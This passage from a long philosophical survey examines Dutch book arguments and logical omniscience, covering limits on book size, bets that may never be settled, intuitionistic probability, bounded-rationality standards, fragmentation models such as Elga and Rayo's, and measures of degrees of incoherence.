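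Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, objects that the test excuses too much. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in "Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy" but only 0.2 in "Ann is taller than Cy". This looks as bad as the mistake about whales. But a bookmaker who does not know what "taller than" means cannot exploit it, because the phrase might mean "next to". (Pust's printed example gives the lower credence to the first half of the conjunction, presumably by a slip, since ordinary logic already forbids that.)

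Pust also doubts that the test protects Charlotte. Some logics treat "my", "now" and "credence" as logical words. In such a logic, the form of her sentence shows that it is about her present credence in some other sentence on the list. The bookmaker can look up that credence and see that she is bound to lose, even if he doesn't know what the other sentence means.

Both objections concern what counts as logic. A broader logic lets the bookmaker catch more of the mistakes that Pust wants to condemn, but it also lets him catch Charlotte. Neither version of the test takes the length of a proof into account.

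### A limit on the size of the book

One can also limit how many sentences the bookmaker may bet on at once. Dragonevskiy sets this limit at *k* and requires that some rule of inference connect the sentences. With *k* = 2, the bookmaker can bet on a sentence and its negation. With *k* = 3, the bookmaker can also bet on the three sentences in a use of modus ponens.

The relative coherence theorem applies to each small group separately. A person is safe from all these bookmakers exactly when her credences in each permitted group are a weighted average of the rows possible for that group. This condition is called local consistency. It gets stricter as *k* increases, and it becomes full coherence once the whole list is a permitted group.

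The gambler with credence 0.5 in each of three horses passes every two-sentence test, because for any pair she can assign probability 0.5 to one horse winning and 0.5 to the other. But a bookmaker who can use all three sentences sells her a bet on each horse for 0.50, or 1.50 in total, and each bet pays 1 if its horse wins. At most one horse wins, so he pays out no more than 1 and gains at least 0.50, which is one sixth of the total stake of 3 (1 per bet).

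No set of true-or-false valuations has the same effect as the two-sentence limit. Her credences add up to 1.5, so they can be an average of rows only if some row has at least two winners. But adding that row would also let a person be certain that both horses will win, which the two-sentence test forbids. The limit is equivalent to adding a row in which each sentence is half true, as Kühr and Mundici's version of the theorem permits.

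A person can pass these tests and still be very incoherent. Suppose a thousand horses run in a race and she has credence 0.1 that each will win. Any ten of these credences add up to 1, so she passes every test on ten sentences. Yet she would pay 100 for a set of bets, one on each horse, that can return at most 1 in total.

One can check for small books efficiently. A list of 100 sentences contains 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight rows, whereas the full table may have about 10³⁰ rows. For any fixed *k*, the number of groups of *k* sentences grows no faster than the *k*th power of the length of the list, so the check takes polynomial time if the possible rows for each group are already given. Finding out whether three very long sentences can all be true together is itself a satisfiability problem. Dragonevskiy uses such books to train language models, with examples from templates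 that fix the possible rows in advance.

Small books can also constrain a person's credences across a long argument. To be safe from a three-sentence book, her credence in *B* must be at least her credence in *A* plus her credence in "if *A* then *B*", minus 1. Her doubt about *B* (1 minus her credence) is therefore at most the sum of her doubts about the two premises, and Dragonevskiy shows that doubts add up this way along a chain of steps. If she is certain of the starting point and each of twenty steps uses one new premise with credence 0.99, her credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.80. If she is certain of all the premises, she must be certain of the conclusion, even if the argument has ten thousand steps. Limiting the size of the book frees her from this requirement only if some of the steps are missing from her list, as they can be in Gaifman's restricted language.

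## What if a bet on a mathematical sentence is never settled?

An agent loses money to a Dutch book only when the bets are settled. A bet on tomorrow's rain will be settled by tomorrow night, but a bet on a mathematical sentence has to wait until somebody proves or refutes the sentence, which may never happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Dutch book theorem holds only if "sure loss" means a loss once the bets are "placed and settled."

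### Bets that stay open

The accepted axioms leave some sentences undecided. One is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute it nor prove it. Someone who bets that it is true can collect only if mathematicians accept a new axiom that implies it.

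Other sentences, such as those about the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰⁰, are decidable, but nobody will ever decide them because the calculation is too long.

A bet can also be easy to settle one way and impossible to settle the other. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, give the example of a bet that a computer program will stop. If it stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this, but if it runs forever, watching it will never show that. They assume that no one can ever discover that a program runs forever, which is too strong, because one can often prove that a program is stuck in a loop. But for any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that covers basic arithmetic, some programs run forever without the axioms being able to prove it, and a person who bets that such a program will never stop is right but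 never collects.

### De Finetti's restriction

De Finetti avoided the problem by assigning probabilities only to events that people can verify. The bettors must agree in advance on what would show whether the event had happened. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that most interpreters have overlooked this restriction. If nobody ever settles a bet, nobody loses it, so coherent and incoherent credences in an unverifiable event do not differ. In later work de Finetti replaced the bookmaker with a penalty based on the squared difference between a person's credence and the truth (1 or 0). Berkovitz points out that this doesn't help, since nobody can calculate the penalty without knowing the truth.

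Flaminio and colleagues call a sentence inaccessible if the bettors can never reach a state of information that settles it. They prove that the only coherent price for such a sentence is 0, since anyone who paid more would be giving money away. In their example, one sentence is about whether it will rain in Russell Square tomorrow, and another is about exactly how many raindrops fell there last winter. Pricing each at 0.5 passes de Finetti's usual test, but the raindrop sentence has to be priced at 0. By the same reasoning, its negation must also be priced at 0, although one of the two must be true.

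This restriction is awkward for mathematics, because people often don't know whether a sentence is decidable. Before Cohen's proof in 1963, a mathematician could not have known whether she was entitled to a credence in the continuum hypothesis. De Finetti thought the idea of verifiability "often vague and illusive" and was willing to accept highly idealised kinds of verification, so he might have allowed the remote digit of π.

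Hacking points out that a bettor collects only when somebody finds out the truth, so a bet on a digit that nobody will compute pays no more than a bet on an undecidable sentence. This suggests keeping credences in all such sentences and asking what a bet is worth if it might never be settled.

### Half of additivity

Suppose a bet on a sentence pays 1 when somebody proves the sentence, and the seller never refunds the price. An agent has credence 0.3 in *A* and 0.3 in "not *A*". By the usual Dutch book argument she is incoherent, because a bookmaker can buy both bets from her for a total of 0.60 and wait to collect 1.

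| What happens | She pays out | Her overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody proves *A* | 1 | −0.40 |
| Somebody refutes *A* | 1 | −0.40 |
| Nobody ever does either | 0 | +0.60 |

Because of the last row, these bets do not guarantee her a loss. The theorem about relative coherence applies here if its rows show what the bets pay instead of what is true. The rows for *A* and "not *A*" are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and their weighted averages are all the pairs of credences that add up to 1 or less. Her credences, 0.3 and 0.3, are the average with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so no other set of bets on these two sentences can guarantee a loss either.

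Half of the addition law for incompatible sentences still holds. Suppose *A* and *B* cannot both be true and an agent has credence 0.7 in "*A* or *B*".

If her credences in *A* and *B* are 0.4 each, a bookmaker sells her bets on both for 0.80 and buys a bet on "*A* or *B*" from her for 0.70. If they are 0.3 each, he buys the two bets from her for 0.60 and sells her the bet on "*A* or *B*" for 0.70. In both cases, she pays 0.10 more than she receives when the bets are made.

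| What somebody eventually proves | Her result with 0.4 and 0.4 | Her result with 0.3 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| *B* | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| "*A* or *B*", but neither one separately | −1.10 | +0.90 |
| None of these | −0.10 | −0.10 |

A proof of *A* is also a proof of "*A* or *B*", so the bet on "*A* or *B*" always pays at least as much as the bets on *A* and *B* together. It can pay more, because people can prove that one of two sentences is true without finding out which. The credences in *A* and *B* may therefore add up to less than the credence in "*A* or *B*", but not to more. An agent may have credence 0.05 in each of the ten possibilities for the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and still be certain that one of them is correct, but she may not have credence 0.12 in each.

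*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) proves more generally that if people may learn only that the truth lies somewhere in a set of cases, and they price bets by their guaranteed payout, then their credences form a belief function. Belief functions generalise probability by letting a person put weight on a set of cases without dividing it among them. In the example of *A* and "not *A*", the person puts a weight of 0.4 on the set containing both.

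When bets may never be settled, only half of additivity still holds, but a reasoner with limited computing power can apply that half to whatever it has worked out so far. Suppose it runs a program that searches for contradictions for a limited time. Hacking's two laws then apply to it, with the program's results in place of a person's knowledge and the second law weakened to an inequality. If the program derives a contradiction from *A* and *B* together, the reasoner's credences in *A* and *B* must add up to no more than its credence in "*A* or *B*".

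An unsuccessful search can also change an agent's credences. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.3 in *A* and 0.3 in "not *A*" thinks that a year's search has an even chance of finding a proof or refutation of *A* if one exists. If the search finds nothing, the weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.15, 0.15 and 0.4, or about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.57 when rescaled to add up to 1. Her credences in *A* and "not *A*" have both fallen. This makes sense if they are prices of bets that pay only on proof, but it would be strange if they measured how likely each sentence is to be true.

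### Intuitionistic probability

One can also keep additivity and stop requiring certainty in "*A* or not *A*". *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2003) does this by replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof. In intuitionistic logic, one may assert "*A* or *B*" only if one can assert *A* or can assert *B*, so "*A* or not *A*" is not a logical truth.

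Weatherson states the laws of probability in a form that works for different logics:

- A logical falsehood has probability 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If *A* entails *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*.
- P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* or *B*) + P(*A* and *B*).

These are the ordinary laws of probability if the logic is classical. With intuitionistic logic, an agent may have credence 0.3 in *A* and 0.3 in "not *A*". Her credence in "*A* and not *A*" is 0, so by the last law her credence in "*A* or not *A*" is 0.6.

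Weatherson is partly addressing theorists who think a person with no evidence about a question should have a low credence in both answers. They usually give up additivity, and he argues that they would do better to give up classical logic. He draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who observed that people who bet on a sentence care less about whether it is true than about whether anyone will discover that it is true. In a murder case that may never be resolved, it can be sensible to offer less than 50 cents each for a bet on guilt and a bet on innocence. These low offers are not due to impatience, because in Weatherson's example the prize earns interest until somebody collects it. Harman thought that replying with a Dutch book would beg the question, since it assumes that one of the two bets must win.

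In the betting argument for these laws, inquiry is a tree whose points are stages of knowledge. Branches lead to later stages at which people know more, but nobody knows whether they will reach any later stage. A bet on *A* wins at the first stage where people know *A*. Weatherson calls an agent incoherent if she puts a higher total value on one list of bets than on another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. If she buys and sells at her credences, a bookmaker can guarantee her a loss by selling her the overpriced list and buying the other from her.

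For the last of the four laws, one list is a pair of bets on *A* and *B*, and the other is a pair of bets on "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*".

| What people know | Wins from *A* and *B* | Wins from "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither *A* nor *B* | 0 | 0 |
| Just one of them | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The pairs always pay the same, so they must have the same price. Weatherson also proves the converse, that an agent who obeys the four laws is never incoherent in this sense. He shows that her credences in any list of sentences add up to the same total as her credences in "at least one of these is true", "at least two are true", and so on up to the length of the list. If bets on one list always pay at least as much as bets on another, each of these statements about the second list entails the matching statement about the first. By the third law, the bets on the first list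 have at least as high a total price.

The argument depends on a rule about when a bet on "*A* or *B*" pays. Weatherson stipulates that it wins only if the bet on *A* or the bet on *B* wins, so it doesn't pay when people know "*A* or *B*" without knowing which is true. But most mathematicians accept classical proofs, and "*A* or not *A*" has a classical proof of a line or two. If a bet pays on any proof that mathematicians accept, an agent with credence 0.6 in "*A* or not *A*" will sell a bet on it for 0.60 and immediately have to pay out 1. The terms of the bet therefore determine whether the agent must give up additivity or certainty in "*A* or not *A*".

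Weatherson's theory still requires logical omniscience under either set of terms. He assumes that bettors and bookmakers are "logically proficient", so that a bet on a sentence wins as soon as people know something that entails it. His agent must be certain of every truth of intuitionistic logic, which is no easier than being certain of every classical truth. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that a sentence of propositional logic is a classical tautology exactly when putting "not not" in front of it gives an intuitionistic one. So the agent may doubt a long classical tautology, but she must be certain that it is not false. The theory doesn't help Savage's agent either, because the calculation of a digit of π is valid in intuitionistic logic. If she is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, she must be certain of the digit.

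### Reasons to add up to 1

Classical credences are still safe from a Dutch book. For example, credences of 0.5 in *A* and 0.5 in "not *A*" are a weighted average of the payout rows, with no weight on the row where the bets stay open. But credences of 0.3 and 0.3 are also safe, so the argument gives an agent no reason to prefer the classical ones.

An agent who thinks a mathematical question might stay open may even have a reason to avoid credences that add up to 1 for a sentence and its negation. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) defines a weak Dutch book as a set of bets on which the buyer can at best break even and might lose. If a bookmaker sells this agent a bet on the sentence and a bet on its negation for 0.5 each, and the winning bet pays 1, she gets her money back if somebody settles the question and loses all of it if nobody does. Strict coherence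 forbids such bets, so it rules out credences of 0.5 and 0.5 for her but allows 0.3 and 0.3.

She could refund the price of any bet that is still open on an agreed date. De Finetti used called-off bets like this to measure conditional credences. If her prices are 0.3 and 0.3, the bookmaker can now buy both bets for 0.60, gain 0.40 if somebody settles the question by that date, and otherwise get his money back. This is a weak Dutch book against her, and she can avoid it only if her two prices add up to 1.

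However, these prices measure her credence in *A* given that somebody settles the question, which may be very different from her credence in *A* itself. Suppose people can learn about a program only by running it. They can discover that it stops but never that it runs forever, so a refundable bet that it will stop is worth 1, even to someone who is almost sure it will run forever.

Accuracy provides a better reason for additivity. Suppose *A* is either true or false, whether or not anyone finds out. If an agent has credences of 0.3 in both *A* and its negation, one credence is off by 0.7 and the other by 0.3, so the squared errors total 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, they total only 0.50, whichever sentence is true. An agent who wants her credences to be close to the truth therefore has a reason to make them add up to 1, even if she will never learn whether *A* is true.

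De Finetti would reply that a penalty nobody can calculate gives her no guidance. Someone who thinks that unsettled sentences are neither true nor false would count both as 0, and credences of 0.3 and 0.3 would then have a lower total penalty, 0.18 against 0.50. This view is hard to accept for sentences about whether a computer program stops. The program either stops or doesn't, and which it does matters to anyone waiting for its output, even if no proof will ever establish how long the wait will be. The view is more plausible for the continuum hypothesis, since mathematicians disagree about whether there is any fact about it that a new axiom could correctly state.

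*Logical Induction* values an unsettled bet by what it would pay in each case that the proofs so far leave possible. In each of these cases, either *A* or "not *A*" is true, so the reasoner's credences are additive in the limit.

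## Is perfect coherence still a standard for those who cannot reach it?

One can keep coherence as demanding as de Finetti made it and accept that everyone falls short. Dogramaci says this view is very popular among Bayesians, who require an ideally rational person to be logically omniscient. Its critics doubt that a requirement nobody can meet is useful for judging people. But anyone who drops the requirement needs another account of how people who aren't logically omniscient should make decisions.

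### A scale that nobody tops

In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) compares perfect coherence to perfect efficiency in a car. No car can be perfectly efficient, but the closer it comes, the better. Similarly, nobody is entirely free of wishful thinking, but it matters how prone to it a person is. On this view, logical omniscience marks the top of a scale, and reasoners are not to blame for falling short of it.

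No one can know every empirical fact either, so one might ask why the ideal requires omniscience only about logic. Richard Foley raised this objection, which resembles Garber's complaint about unequal treatment. Christensen's 2004 book answers, in a passage quoted in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015), that good thinking includes respecting logical relations, for example by not being more confident of "*A* and *B*" than of *A*. Someone who eliminated every mistake of this kind would be logically omniscient but might still know very little about the world. Kelly, the hiker who never concludes that she is in danger from the bear, has a fault in her thinking, whereas her friend Cherry simply doesn't know that Kelly is near a bear cub.

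This explains why some logical ignorance is a fault, but Kelly's case involves only one missing step, and other conclusions are ten thousand steps away. Someone who has not reached such a conclusion may have made no mistake in the steps she did take. Christensen's answer covers her only if leaving out a step is the same kind of fault as getting one wrong.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

A common objection to the ideal is that people can only be required to do what they can do. As Smithies sets it out, if rationality requires logical omniscience, then a person ought to be logically omniscient, and if she ought to be, she can be. She can't be, so rationality does not require it.

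He replies that "ought" has a thick sense and a thin one. In the thick sense, people deserve blame for failing to do what they ought to do, and "ought" does imply "can". In the thin sense, "ought" only states a standard, so jugglers ought to keep their balls in the air however clumsy they are. The argument relies on the thin sense in its first step and the thick sense in its second.

We often judge beliefs without regard to the believer's abilities. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. The belief is irrational even though they cannot give it up. Christensen's 2004 book makes the general point that "we need not grade on effort." This seems enough to defeat the objection, but it doesn't show that the ideal is worth having, because most people can meet the standard that a person with Capgras delusion fails, whereas nobody can be logically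 omniscient.

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) explains how both standards can apply to the same person. What someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possible outcomes and on which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and rely on the library's rules. Likewise, a person ought to be certain of a theorem, but given that she has found no proof, she may be right to have some doubt.

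The comparison with the library also brings out a weakness, because a library has a rule for people who are late, while the Dutch book theorem has no comparable rule for people who are incoherent. Carr accepts that the ideal rules fix only the top of the ranking, and that credences closer to the ideal are not always better. In an example from Smithies, someone gets a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences that contradict theorems, all so complicated that she can only guess which are which. The ideal credences are 1 for the theorems and 0 for the rest, but the reasonable credence for her is 0.5 in every sentence. If she guessed and happened to match the ideal closely, she would not have reasoned any better.

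Smithies concludes that a person comes closer to the ideal by reasoning better, whatever her credences turn out to be. But coherence is a condition on credences, so it does not determine which of two people with incoherent credences reasoned better. This is the best argument for seeking a standard other than coherence.

### Doubting one's own proof

Christensen himself came to doubt that coherence is an ideal at all, because it can require certainty that would be unreasonable even for someone capable of it. Suppose he proves a somewhat complex theorem and checks the proof several times. He should be very confident of the theorem, but he shouldn't bet his house against a nickel that it is correct. If the house is worth 300,000 dollars, the bet makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in six million, and he has made mistakes balancing his checkbook. Coherence nevertheless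 requires him to have credence 1 in the theorem.

He strengthens the case by supposing that a trusted colleague tells him someone has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors they don't notice, and the other 1% are immune. Even if he is immune and his proof is correct, he would be irrational to dismiss the warning. He concludes that the ideals of rationality conflict for people with limited information, because respecting logic can require them to ignore evidence about their own mistakes.

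Smithies replies that ideal standards require accepting the bet on the house while ordinary standards require refusing it. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* rejects this reply, arguing that even a thinker who never makes mistakes would be dogmatic if she kept her beliefs about logic despite evidence that they were irrational. Smithies's position is consistent, and his ideal reasoner wins the nickel. But she does so by ignoring a warning that any sensible person would take seriously, so she is a poor model for people who have to decide how far to trust their own proofs.

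### Which limits excuse a person?

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that limits matter to thinking in the same way as they matter to action. Nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder, and even someone who could walk from Oxford to London may be irrational to do so when there is a train. He therefore recommends judging how people reason as well as what they end up believing. A good shortcut may ignore some evidence or leave some inferences undrawn, and this may make the resulting credences incoherent. The person still reasoned well if the only way to avoid the incoherence was a method that wasted effort. Lopez-Wild complains that the ideal standard, by contrast, does not distinguish a careful planner from someone who relies on horoscopes, because both are incoherent.

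One of Carr's two objections to standards of this kind is that they depend on convention. She imagines a Fictional Lagrange who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares, directly from the Peano axioms. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people can trust one another's conclusions only if they share a small set of approved rules, and that a different set would have worked equally well.

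She also objects that there is no principled way to decide which limits count as excuses. People usually excuse slow thinking and limited memory but not overconfidence about one's driving. Yet all three are widespread, and people can improve on each to some extent.

Thorstad answers that a theory of limited reasoners need not rely on convention. It could, for example, require people to use the most accurate methods available to them. On excuses, he proposes that the limits that count are those of a person's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of her mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. These include the capacity of her working memory, but not her choice of a bad method or her opinion of her driving.

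This deals with Carr's examples, but ignorance of logic is harder to classify. Before Tarski published his method for deciding statements about real numbers, mathematicians had the mental capacity to follow it but didn't know it. Thorstad can still excuse them, because he also takes into account the effort reasoning requires, and nobody could have been expected to spend years looking for a method that might not exist. The excuse then depends on how hard the search was as well as on the architecture.

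Lopez-Wild points out that Thorstad's standard varies from person to person, which seems right for a standard meant to judge how well people use the abilities they have. The ideal also requires a choice about which truths it covers. Smithies thinks it should cover more than the truths of logic but not all necessary truths, since those include "water is H₂O". He prefers everything that ideal reasoning could establish conclusively without observation. In another reply to Carr, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues that anyone who wants norms free of convention and context must also check that the results of idealised theories hold in less ideal settings.

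### What no program can do

Lopez-Wild looks for a standard that is the same for everyone but not out of reach. He keeps the Bayesian norms but requires that a program be able to satisfy them. If no program can satisfy a norm, no person can either, so he concludes that it is not a norm for real agents. This is a weak form of "ought implies can", because it makes no allowance for limited time or memory.

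The approach can also add requirements. Countable additivity extends ordinary additivity from finitely many incompatible events to infinite lists of them. It rules out giving credence 0 to every number in a lottery over all the whole numbers, because those credences would have to add up to 1. De Finetti did not accept it as a requirement. Lopez-Wild proves that additive credences over events built from a countable list of basic ones are countably additive if a program can compute them. He therefore considers countable additivity the right norm for limited reasoners.

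However, the approach has odd results for logical omniscience. The program that reasons about a world with a single object is coherent, so coherence survives as a norm because a program can achieve it. But every computable agent who gives Robinson arithmetic any credence is incoherent. An agent who is certain that 0 = 1 would then meet the norm, while one who thinks that the axioms of arithmetic might be true would violate it. Lopez-Wild could reply that no program can combine coherence with an open mind about arithmetic, so nobody has to. He would then have to say which of the two a person should give up.

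His standard also gives no help to Savage's agent, because a program can compute any digit of π.

### Watson and the note

A person may have to act on a logical question before she has answered it. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) use an example to show that standard decision theory goes wrong in such cases. Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a difficult logic problem and will explode a bomb unless Watson gives the right answer by noon. Watson has never thought about the problem, experienced logicians take hours to solve it, and noon is seconds away. He then learns that Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note would take a tiny bit of effort, and it is clearly rational for Watson to look.

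In standard decision theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected value according to her coherent credences. Suppose there are ten possible answers, giving the right one is worth 1,000,000 to Watson, and looking at the note reduces his payoff by 1.

| Watson's credences | Value of answering at once | Value of looking first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the right answer | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
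| 0.1 in each answer | 100,000 | 999,999 |

The right answer follows by logic, so only the first row is coherent. In that row Watson already knows the answer, so looking at the note would gain him nothing and the effort would be irrational. A defender of the ideal might accept this and say that a fully rational Watson would give the answer without looking. Elga and Rayo respond that looking is surely reasonable in some sense for the actual Watson, and that the standard theory cannot capture that sense.

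The obvious repair, which is to drop the assumption of logical omniscience and let Watson have any credences he likes, permits too much. It allows him to look at the note, but it also allows him to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which is irrational for anyone who understands "and". Requiring him only to respect obvious entailments doesn't help, because chains of obvious steps lead to conclusions that are far from obvious, as with the closure conditions that Hacking rejected.

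Deleting the assumption also makes it unclear what a person should choose. Suppose a pianist is deciding whether to press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same action, but if her credences need not be coherent, the two descriptions may have different expected values. Learning from evidence raises the same problem, because conditionalizing on "sunny and windy" and on "windy and sunny" may give different results. Elga and Rayo don't claim that these problems are insoluble, but a theory without coherence needs a rule for choosing between descriptions.

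### Information for one task and not another

Their own theory gives a person several sets of credences, each coherent. It develops an idea from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker that information can be available to a person for some purposes but not others. For example, two people are trying to fill in a crossword answer that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and would spell it correctly in an essay, but only one of them thinks of it. The other person has the information available for writing essays but not for solving the crossword.

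Elga and Rayo use an access table to represent a person. Each row pairs a type of situation with the credences she has in it, and she should choose the option with the highest expected value by the credences in the row for her present situation. Her credences are about possible worlds, including worlds in which people use words like "and" differently, so she can be coherent and still doubt a sentence that is a logical truth. But if she understands "and", "or" and "not", in each row she must be certain that these words work normally when applied to the sentences she is attending to.

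She therefore respects each obvious entailment when she has the relevant sentences in mind. She isn't logically omniscient, because no single row has to contain all the steps of a long proof. Just before noon, Watson is attending to the problem as a whole and not to its parts, so his row can give credence 0.1 to each answer. According to that row, he should look at the note.

The theory also covers what happens when Watson has time to think. Moriarty offers him, for £5, a bet that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where *S* means that it is sunny and *W* that it is windy:

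((*S* and not *W*) or *S*) and (not (*W* and *S*) and ((*S* and *W*) or *W*)).

At first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true. If his credence is 0.3, he expects to gain £25 by buying the bet. But he can consider the parts one at a time, and notice that the first part, "(*S* and not *W*) or *S*", is true exactly when *S* is, and that the last part is true exactly when *W* is. The whole sentence therefore requires sun and wind but also forbids having both. He conditionalizes on each insight in every row of his table. His credence in the sentence ends up at 0, and he declines the bet. Deciding which part to think about next is a choice like any other, so he should consider a new part if he expects the insight to be worth the effort.

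### Is the theory too strict, or too simple?

Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with an example that shows how demanding even their theory can be. A poker player is waiting for a card from a shuffled deck and attending to two sentences, "it is an ace" and "it is a heart". Her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts. Under their theory, her credence in "it is an ace or a heart" must be exactly 16/52. Many people would not see this at once, and it seems harsh to call them irrational.

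Elga and Rayo accept the point but answer that their rule is a simple model. They say a realistic one would adjust the meaning of "obvious" to the person's abilities, and they don't expect any single meaning to suit every purpose. This reply handles the case of the poker player, but it makes what rationality requires depend on who is judging and why, which is what Carr objects to in standards for limited people.

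Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, has a different objection to models that divide a person's knowledge into fragments. A weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. He knows that his opponent can move the bishop, that he will then have only two replies, and that each reply allows a mating move, but he has not put these facts together. Schwarz points out that people can typically combine two or three facts and fail only with seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this, though they seem to explain the chess player's mistake.

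Elga and Rayo could reply that the player has access to only a few of the facts in any one situation, so he has to go through several to find the checkmate. This fits the pattern, but it requires a large table. The credences in each row are coherent, so any row that contained all the facts would also contain the checkmate. If the player can combine any three of eight facts but no more, he needs a separate row for each of the 56 groups of three, and the theory doesn't explain why the limit is three. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be broad enough to describe a person's behaviour systematically, because a table with very specific rows might merely list what she would do in each situation. Schwarz thinks a better model would have to describe how people store and retrieve information, and he is not sure that a simple one exists.

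## Is it better to be less incoherent?

Christensen's comparison with cars assumes that incoherence comes in degrees, as fuel efficiency does, but de Finetti's test gives only a yes or a no. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of three equally likely outcomes will happen, and rounds her credences to 0.33. They add up to 0.99, so she is incoherent, and she still would be if she rounded to ten decimal places. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) ask whether the two roundings are equally defective.

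An agent's guaranteed loss can't settle whether it is better to be less incoherent, because the loss depends on the size of the bets. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain on both days of the weekend and 0.4 in rain on Saturday loses at least 0.20 if each bet pays 1, and at least 200 if each pays 1,000. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on language models, treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test.

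### Loss per unit of what?

To measure incoherence, one has to divide the sure loss by the size of the book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, proposed two ways of doing this, and developed the idea in papers in 2002 and 2003. They compare the loss with an escrow, a deposit that would cover what one of the parties might lose. For a single bet, the escrow is the most that party could lose. For several bets, the simplest rule is to add the escrows.

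Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in *A* and 0.5 in "not *A*". A bookmaker sells her a bet on each at those prices, and each bet pays 1 if it wins. She spends 1.10 and gets back 1 whether or not *A* is true, so she loses 0.10.

| Divide her loss by | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most she could lose on each bet | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.091 |
| The most the bookmaker could lose on each bet | 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.111 |
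| The stakes, meaning what each bet pays | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.05 |

Dividing by her possible losses works badly for logical truths. If her credence in a tautology is 0.999, she sells a bet on it for 0.999 and has to pay 1. She loses 0.001, which is also the most she could lose, so the result is 1. It is also 1 if her credence is 0.2, because she loses 0.8 out of a possible 0.8. Dividing by the stake gives 0.001 and 0.8, which is more sensible. Seidenfeld and colleagues recommend dividing by the stake for failures of logical omniscience, and point out that only this version changes continuously with the credences.

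### Arbitrage profit is a distance

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar 2026) measures incoherence by the arbitrage profit, which is the largest gain a bookmaker can guarantee when his stakes add up to at most 1. This profit equals the smallest number such that the agent could become coherent by changing each of her credences by at most that number.

To prove this, let *c* be her credences and let *b* be the bookmaker's stakes, positive where he buys a bet from her and negative where he sells her one. His gain on a row *v* is *b* · (*v* − *c*). He wants to maximize his lowest gain, so we can imagine an opponent who sees *b* and then picks the worst row for him.

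Letting the opponent also pick any weighted average *m* of the rows makes no difference. The bookmaker's gain on *m* is the same weighted average of his gains on the rows, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. By de Finetti's theorem, these averages are exactly the coherent credences.

The order doesn't matter here, so the opponent can go first, even though going second is usually an advantage. This follows from the minimax theorem, which applies because the gain is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets.

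Once the opponent has chosen *m*, the bookmaker does best by putting his whole stake on the sentence where *m* and *c* differ most. He buys if *m* is higher there and sells if it is lower, and he gains exactly the difference. The opponent therefore picks the coherent *m* that makes the largest difference as small as possible:

arbitrage profit = min over coherent *m* of the largest |*mᵢ* − *cᵢ*|.

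Credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in *A* and "not *A*" must fall by a total of 0.10 to be coherent. If the agent lowers each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, neither changes by more than 0.05, and any other split would change one of them by more. The bookmaker's best book also earns him 0.05, because he sells her half a bet on each sentence for a total of 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whatever happens.

Other limits on the stakes correspond to other distances. If each stake may be as large as 1, for example, the bookmaker's guaranteed gain is the total of the changes the reasoner has to make instead of the largest change. Dragonevskiy credits Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger (2015) with the general result that measures based on Dutch books and on distance coincide.

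The choice of limit can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent. The gambler with credence 0.5 in each of three horses has an arbitrage profit of about 0.167, while the one with credence 0.1 in each of a thousand horses has only 0.099. But the second gambler's credences add up to 99 more than they should, and the first gambler's to only 0.5 more. Arbitrage profit measures an agent's worst mistake relative to the stakes needed to exploit it, so adding more mistakes of the same size doesn't raise it. For this reason Julia Staffel, a philosopher who works on degrees of rationality, prefers to limit each stake separately.

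### Closer to the truth in every case

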